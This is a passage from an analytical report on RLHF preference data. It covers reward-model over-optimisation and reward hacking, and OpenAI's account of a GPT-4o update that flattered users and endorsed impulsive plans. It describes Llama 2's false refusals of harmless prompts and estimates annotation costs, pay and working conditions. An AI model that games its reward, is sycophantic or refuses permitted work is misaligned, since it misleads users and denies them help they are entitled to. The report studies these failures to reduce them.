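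*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) tries to make the reward model itself less prone to such biases. On pairs where the worse answer was deliberately longer, a standard reward model's scores correlated with length at 0.49. The paper's design, which builds each score from a small number of non-negative factors, lowered this to 0.12, although nobody had specified length as a bias to correct. When the reward models were used to pick the best of many answers, stronger selection led to over-optimisation with the standard model but not with the new one.

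They also trained a chatbot with PPO, using the new reward model. Two experts preferred its answers in 51% of cases and the starting model's in 31%. That comparison doesn't show how much the new design contributed, because the experts didn't judge a chatbot trained with a standard reward model.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI has described a case in a product that millions of people used. An update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing it within days of its release.

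In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

A new reward signal can turn a rare behaviour into a common one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the main reward takes 0.2 points off a flattering answer. At β = 0.1, and starting from a model that flatters half the time, the ideal policy flatters 12% of the time. If users' ratings add 0.5 points for flattery, the total becomes +0.3 and the ideal policy flatters 95% of the time. OpenAI did not publish the real numbers.

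Standard tests missed the problem. OpenAI's offline evaluations looked good, and users in a trial seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. The episode gives some support to using trained people, since they noticed what ordinary users' ratings had rewarded, though their judgement helps only if the developer acts on it.

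### What trained annotators change

Guidelines work best against a bias the developer already knows about. The developer can tell annotators to ignore compliments, test whether they do, and reject the labels of those who don't. Suppose training reduces the bias towards flattery from 0.5 points to 0.1. Annotators would then choose the flattering answer in 52.5% of otherwise equal pairs instead of 62%, but at β = 0.1 the ideal policy would still flatter 73% of the time.

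The smaller bias is also much harder to detect. About 130 suitable comparisons would usually reveal the original bias, but detecting the smaller one as reliably would take about 3,000. The main benefit of training annotators may therefore be its effect on short runs. The advantage of a flattering answer falls from 0.25 to 0.05, so real differences in quality have more influence on each update, and a run that stops early leaves less bias in the policy.

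Training can also give all annotators the same bias, which PPO then amplifies, whereas opposite tastes in a crowd would partly cancel. Working conditions might create shared bias too. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesise that sustained stress could change what annotators reward, but they have not yet tested this. People who work for the same vendor might move between labelling harmful content and comparing answers, under the same deadlines and monitoring. If stress made them all favour emotionally intense reassurance, for example, they would still agree with one another and pass the usual checks. The hypothesis would also apply to crowd workers, but people in a single managed workforce share more of their working conditions.

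There is little direct evidence on whether trained annotators reduce sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues tested three reward models, including one from the Peking University group that trained and checked its annotators closely. That model favoured agreement on about the same share of prompts as the other two. The group's annotation guidelines focused on harm, so this may only mean that training doesn't remove biases it never addresses. The models also differed in size and design.

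Llama 2's false refusals seem to come from annotators consistently applying a policy that was too strict. Touvron and colleagues trained six versions of the model with the same set of about 900,000 helpfulness examples, but varied the number of safety examples from none to about 100,000. As the amount of safety data increased, false refusals rose from 15% to 27% on Meta's set of harmless prompts that only sounded dangerous. They remained very rare on ordinary prompts.

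But this experiment probably did not involve PPO. The paper describes it as varying the safety data "in the RLHF stage", yet it cites the recipe for supervised fine-tuning, with two passes over the data starting from the pretrained model. The experiment shows that more safety data made the model more cautious, but not that PPO amplified the caution or that annotators caused it. The 15% rate with no safety data must have come from something other than that data.

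The scores of individual answers are better evidence that the reward was at fault. One prompt asked what "sex in a pan", a dessert, tastes like. The version trained without safety data wrongly called it a Thai dish but did treat it as food, while the version trained with all the safety data warned against sexual activity with a pan.

| Answer | Safety score | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| Treats it as food | 0.53 | 0.18 |
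| Warns against sex with a pan | 0.92 | 0.07 |

If Meta had tagged this prompt as risky, PPO would have used the safety scores and pushed the model towards the absurd warning. Without the tag, it would have used the helpfulness scores and favoured the answer about food. This example shows that the safety model could reward a needless refusal, though not how often it did. Meta's annotators judged safety mainly on prompts they had written to provoke unsafe answers, so they may have had few chances to mark such a refusal as the worse choice.

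The average helpfulness score stayed about the same as Meta added safety data, so it didn't reveal the model's excess caution. The researchers noticed the caution by talking to the model, and only then measured it.

Collecting new comparisons in each round could correct such faults, since annotators see the latest model's outputs. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites work showing that retraining the reward model on fresh feedback slows over-optimisation, though each round helps less than the one before.

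PPO can also make a bias harder to correct by leaving fewer pairs in which annotators can choose against it. If the policy flatters half the time, half of all pairs contain one flattering answer and one plain one, so annotators can show which they prefer. If it flatters 99.3% of the time, only 1.3% of pairs do. Meta partly avoided this problem by sampling from both its new model and the previous one. If the previous model still flattered only half the time, half the pairs would contain one answer of each kind. But annotators who like flattery would choose the flattering answer in most of those pairs, and the new batch would teach the reward model the same bias.

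## What a reliable preference dataset costs

Trained annotators usually cost more per comparison than crowd workers, but a developer also pays for tests, guidelines and checks, and for comparisons it never uses. The relevant figure is the full cost per comparison used to train the reward model. Developers rarely publish it, so any estimate has to combine a few reported prices with assumptions.

### Fixed costs and costs per comparison

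Writing guidelines costs about as much for 10,000 comparisons as for a million. Total annotator pay grows with the number of comparisons, and the cost of testing annotators depends on how many the developer needs.

| Cost | What makes it grow |
|---|---|
| Guidelines | More rules and more revisions |
| Labelling software | A more complicated task |
| Recruitment and testing | More annotators, a lower pass rate, higher turnover |
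| Pay | More comparisons, more minutes on each, higher hourly rates |
| Review | Checking a larger share of the comparisons |
| Discarded batches | Unclear guidelines, careless work |
| Stale data | A model that changes quickly |

These costs combine as

cost per usable comparison = F / N + (pay + vendor's margin + review) / (1 − w)

where F is the fixed cost, N is the number of usable comparisons, and w is the share that the developer discards or that goes stale.

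Suppose a vendor pays annotators $55 an hour and each comparison takes three minutes, or $2.75 in pay. A 50% markup brings the price to $4.13. Having a second person check one comparison in ten raises it to $4.54, and if one in five comparisons is lost, each usable one costs $5.67. Fixed costs of $100,000 add another $0.10 per comparison in a dataset of a million, but $5 in a dataset of 20,000. The markup, losses and fixed costs are invented, but a small dataset can cost much more per comparison than a large one. Lambert reports that many new teams skip human data and use AI feedback or existing reward models, and this difference in cost may be one reason.

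Testing adds little to the cost of each comparison if annotators stay. If the tests take four hours at $50 an hour and 35% of candidates pass, as at Peking University, testing costs about $570 per successful recruit. That is 11 cents per comparison for an annotator who makes 5,000, but $2.86 for one who leaves after 200.

Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on preference data that never reached a final model, and calls this a cost of doing business. In his example of a small contract, a developer pays about $500,000 and receives weekly batches over six weeks. The developer should expect to throw out more data from the first weeks, which are for calibration, than from later ones. By the fourth or fifth week, the comparisons should be visibly improving the model. If they aren't, the developer still has to take the remaining batches, which compare answers from a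 model it no longer trusts.

Starting with a small batch limits how much money is wasted if the guidelines contain a mistake. At $5 per comparison, the batch Meta collected for Llama 2 in the first week would have cost about $28,000, and the last batch about $1.25 million.

### What researchers have paid

Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Elephant in the Room*, paid three postgraduates $0.05 per judgement and expected each one to take about 20 seconds, which works out at $9 an hour. That price is now mainly of historical interest, and it was for comparing and scoring chatbot answers to evaluate trained models, not to supply training data.

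Longer texts cost more to annotate. To build a test set of AI-written and human-written stories, Xia, Peng and colleagues (*StoryAlign*, 2026) hired students of English to judge sets of four stories. They spent about $10,000 on 1,133 verified sets, or roughly $9 a set, including building and maintaining the annotation software. They dropped 91 sets because annotators weren't sure which story was best. For some sets, annotators only had to confirm a ranking that AI models had proposed, which took about 30% less time than ranking the stories from scratch.

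The lawyers who contributed to JudgmentBench are the most expensive annotators for whom figures are available. Yang and colleagues valued their time at $48,500, using $1,000 an hour for lawyers from partner firms and $125 an hour for those recruited through Snorkel AI, a data company. Much of the work was unpaid, so this is an estimate of its value, not what was paid. The lawyers produced 1,530 comparisons and 1,539 rubric scores, at an average value of about $16 per judgement. The comparisons took less than half as long as the rubric scores, so each comparison was worth at most about $10.50 if the same mix of lawyers did both. The estimate excludes the cost of writing the legal tasks and rubrics, which already existed.

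A legal comparison at $10.50 costs 210 times as much as one of the five-cent judgements. At the lower legal rate, $10.50 buys about five minutes of work. That is 15 times as long as the postgraduates spent on a judgement, and the hourly rate is 14 times theirs. The time an annotator needs can therefore affect the price as much as the annotator's qualifications do.

### Hourly rates in December 2026

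The broadest current figures come from AITraining.jobs, a job board that collects advertisements from data vendors and other platforms. On 5 December 2026, its *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026) gave a median of $50 an hour across 3,262 advertised rates, with a typical range of $35 to $150. These are advertised rates for many kinds of AI training work, so they don't show what annotators earn or what vendors charge developers.

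Generalists can earn close to the median. Mercor's *Generalist (Must own MacBook)* role offers $50–60 an hour for writing research questions, answers and evaluation materials. But Mercor uses "generalist" to mean someone with a recent or unfinished master's degree, or a bachelor's degree from a prestigious institution and two or three years' experience.

Specialists' rates depend heavily on who is hiring. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* lists a median of $90 an hour for mathematics and science roles open to US residents. In medicine and nursing, the median was $180 at the highest-paying platform and $37 at the lowest; in law, it was $141 and $20. Some of these gaps reflect different countries and tasks, but even among roles open to US residents in the same broad kind of work, the best-paying platform typically offered more than four times as much as the worst. A developer that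 budgets by profession alone could therefore be wrong by a factor of several.

Other workers earn much less. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by a technology workers' union and an advocacy group, found that 160 US data workers earned a median of $15 an hour.

| Hourly pay | 20 seconds per comparison | 3 minutes | 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15, median in the US survey | $0.08 | $0.75 | $2.50 |
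| $50, median advertised rate | $0.28 | $2.50 | $8.33 |
| $90, mathematics and science | $0.50 | $4.50 | $15.00 |
| $180, medicine at the best-paying platform | $1.00 | $9.00 | $30.00 |

These figures cover only pay, not the vendor's margin. A doctor who spends ten minutes checking a dose costs $30, while a generalist who spends 20 seconds on the same pair costs 28 cents but has probably not checked anything.

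### What Llama 2's comparisons might have cost

Meta did not publish what it paid for its 1,418,091 comparisons. Lambert estimated the cost at about $8 million, or $5.64 each, in Interconnects' *Llama 2 follow-up* of July 2023. Lambert's first estimate was about $20 million, after confusing prompts with conversation turns, of which there were about four per prompt. Lambert estimated that the whole Llama 2 project cost $20–45 million.

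In *The Economics of Alignment*, a blog post arguing for AI labels, jmamath assumes a far lower price of $0.30 to $0.67 per comparison. That price excludes project management, quality checks and delays.

| Price per comparison | Total for Llama 2 | Hourly budget at 3 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| $0.30 | $0.43 million | $6 |
| $0.67 | $0.95 million | $13 |
| $1 | $1.42 million | $20 |
| $5 | $7.09 million | $100 |
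| $10 | $14.18 million | $200 |

The result depends mostly on how long each comparison took. Meta's answers averaged 234 tokens, so two of them come to roughly 350 words, which take most people about a minute and a half to read. Annotators also had to write prompts, grade their preferences and add safety labels, so three minutes per comparison is a reasonable guess. Later turns in a conversation may have gone faster because the annotator already knew the subject.

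If each comparison took three minutes, a price of $0.30 would cover only $6 an hour even if the vendor took nothing, which seems too low for annotators who had passed four tests. A price of $10 would cover $200 an hour, more than most advertised specialist rates today. A price between $2 and $6 seems most plausible, which would put the total between about $3 million and $9 million.

Meta may also have paid for comparisons missing from the published count, such as the unsafe choices it left out of the safety data. A bulk discount could have lowered the bill.

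### When five times the price is too much

By the earlier calculation, one label from a trained annotator who is right 84% of the time carries as much information as 1.85 labels from crowd workers who are right 75% of the time. Suppose a crowd worker's label costs $1 and a trained annotator's costs $5. With $100,000, a developer can buy 100,000 labels from crowd workers or 20,000 from trained annotators, which carry as much information as 37,000 crowd labels. If random error were the only difference, crowd labels would be a much better buy, and a trained annotator's label would be worth at most $1.85.

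Review narrows the gap. If the developer spends $3.71 checking each comparison from either group, the total cost per comparison rises to $4.71 for crowd workers and $8.71 for trained annotators, and the two groups offer equal value for money. If only the crowd's labels need checking, spending $1.70 on each is enough to make the groups equal. Discarding bad work has a smaller effect, since the developer would have to throw away 63% of the crowd's labels, and none of the trained annotators', to make them equal.

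Hard technical questions can reverse the result. Suppose a specialist at $180 an hour is right 90% of the time and a crowd worker at $15 an hour takes just as long. The specialist's label costs 12 times as much, but it carries 64 times as much information if the crowd worker is right 55% of the time. The specialist is the better buy as long as the crowd worker is right less than about 62% of the time.

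Shared bias is another reason to prefer trained annotators, if training reduces it. Suppose that in pairs where the answers differ only in that one flatters the user, crowd workers favour the flattering answer by 0.5 points and trained annotators by 0.1. After correcting for flipped labels, the random uncertainty in the estimated gap is about 4/√n for n crowd labels and 2.9/√n for n trained ones. The typical total error is √(bias² + uncertainty²).

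| Spent on such pairs | Error with crowd labels at $1 | Error with trained labels at $5 |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| $1,000 | 0.52 | 0.23 |
| $10,000 | 0.50 | 0.12 |

Crowd workers are slightly better on budgets up to $114. Above that, more crowd labels barely help, because nearly all the remaining error is bias. Even if training reduced the bias only from 0.5 to 0.4, trained annotators would be the better buy above about $300. But if training didn't reduce the bias at all, the crowd would be better at any budget.

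A failed training run can cost more than the labels. About 54,000 labels from trained annotators carry as much information as 100,000 from crowd workers, but they cost $270,000 instead of $100,000. If a failed run costs $1 million in computing, evaluation, replacement data and delay, the extra $170,000 is worth paying when it lowers the chance of failure by at least 17 percentage points. No published experiment measures how the chance of failure differs between the two kinds of labels.

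Developers also can't tell from the reward during training whether a run is failing. Liu and colleagues trained the same chatbot by PPO with four reward models of roughly equal size. Rewards were highest in the run that used Beaver-7B, but people preferred that chatbot's answers to the ones chosen in Anthropic's dataset only 51% of the time. The chatbot trained with Starling-7B had the lowest rewards, yet people preferred its answers 80% of the time. A developer might therefore pay for a whole run, and then for human evaluation, before discovering that the run had failed.

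Beaver-7B came from the Peking University group that checked its annotators closely, while Starling-7B was trained on AI labels. The reward models also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that the AI labels were better. Beaver-7B matched the helpfulness labels in the test data only 25% of the time, far less often than guessing would, so it had probably learned to score something different from what the test measured. Careful labelling is wasted if a developer uses the reward model for the wrong purpose.

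### Employees or vendors

A developer that employs its annotators can put them in daily contact with its researchers, change their instructions without renegotiating a contract and keep its plans inside the company. But it has to pay them even when there is nothing to label. If an employee costs $60 an hour including benefits and a vendor charges $90, the employee is cheaper only if labelling fills more than two-thirds of the paid hours. Meta's 14 weekly batches would have filled only about a quarter of a year.

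Vendors can provide large numbers of people for short periods. Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That averages about $133 each, or less than two and a half hours' work at its generalist rate. Mercor warns in its listing that projects can end early.

The flexibility has limits, however. Lambert says developers must book work in mathematics or coding weeks ahead, and can't always postpone it when later data would be more useful. Vendors tend to prioritise large or famous customers, and some have delivered what they owed only after a customer threatened legal or financial action. Vendors' standard contracts often forbid developers to release the resulting data or models openly.

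Confidentiality is harder to protect when rivals use the same vendor. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both been customers of Mercor. On one Mercor project, managers referred to the developer only as "the client" and didn't tell workers what the project was for. This secrecy protects the developer's plans, but workers who don't know a task's purpose will find it harder to judge cases the guidelines don't cover.

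A developer's needs can change quickly even when it has its own annotation staff. In September 2025, xAI, the Elon Musk company that makes the chatbot Grok, laid off at least 500 people from its annotation team, according to a Business Insider report relayed in Reuters' *xAI Lays Off Hundreds of Generalist AI Tutors* (2025). Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* (2025) quotes xAI's notice to workers that it no longer needed most generalist tutors, and a post in which it promised to increase its team of specialist tutors tenfold.

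The layoffs and the plan are well documented, but it is less clear whether xAI carried the plan out. In June 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot* (2026) reported that the company had recruited accountants, scientists and comedians early in the year, then paused hiring. A few days later, Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026) described a team that still included hundreds of experts. None of these reports gives evidence that the specialists produced better labels. xAI may have wanted them for different work, such as writing difficult problems, rather than for better answers to the same comparisons.

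The episode shows the cost of employing people directly. The workers lost access to xAI's systems immediately, but the company said it would pay them until their contracts ended or until 30 November. For 500 full-time workers, that could mean paying for up to 220,000 hours in which they produced no labels.

### How pay and deadlines affect labels

Labels that seem cheap can turn out to be expensive if poor conditions lead annotators to guess. If an annotator guesses on one comparison in five, the labels carry 36% less information, because the information is proportional to the square of the share judged carefully. A developer could therefore pay up to 56% more per comparison for an equally skilled annotator who never guesses, and still get as much information for its money.

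A survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity found conditions that might encourage workers to guess. 87% of respondents said they regularly received tasks they hadn't been adequately trained for. Among those whose tasks came with an estimated completion time, more than half said it was often too short to do the work accurately. Respondents did many kinds of data work, and a union's survey may attract people with complaints. The survey also recorded workers' opinions about accuracy and didn't measure errors in their labels. Still, a developer that pays for detailed guidelines gains little if the vendor doesn't give annotators time to apply them.

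Insecure work may have a similar effect. One Mercor worker interviewed by 凤凰网 lost a project without warning a few days after starting it. Her next offer came on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes before the introductory meeting, and after the meeting she rated chatbot conversations until she could no longer stay awake. One account can't show how common this is, but someone who fears that the work will end the next day has good reason to continue when too tired to judge well.

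Workers also spend unpaid time waiting for tasks, which the price of a label doesn't include. Two-thirds of those in the US survey spent at least three hours a week waiting, and only 30% said they were paid when no tasks were available. Someone who works 29 paid hours at $15 and waits three more without pay earns $13.59 an hour. Paying for the waiting time would add about 10% to the cost of labour, or 8 cents to a three-minute comparison. It would pay for itself if it persuaded annotators who guess on one comparison in 20 to stop guessing.
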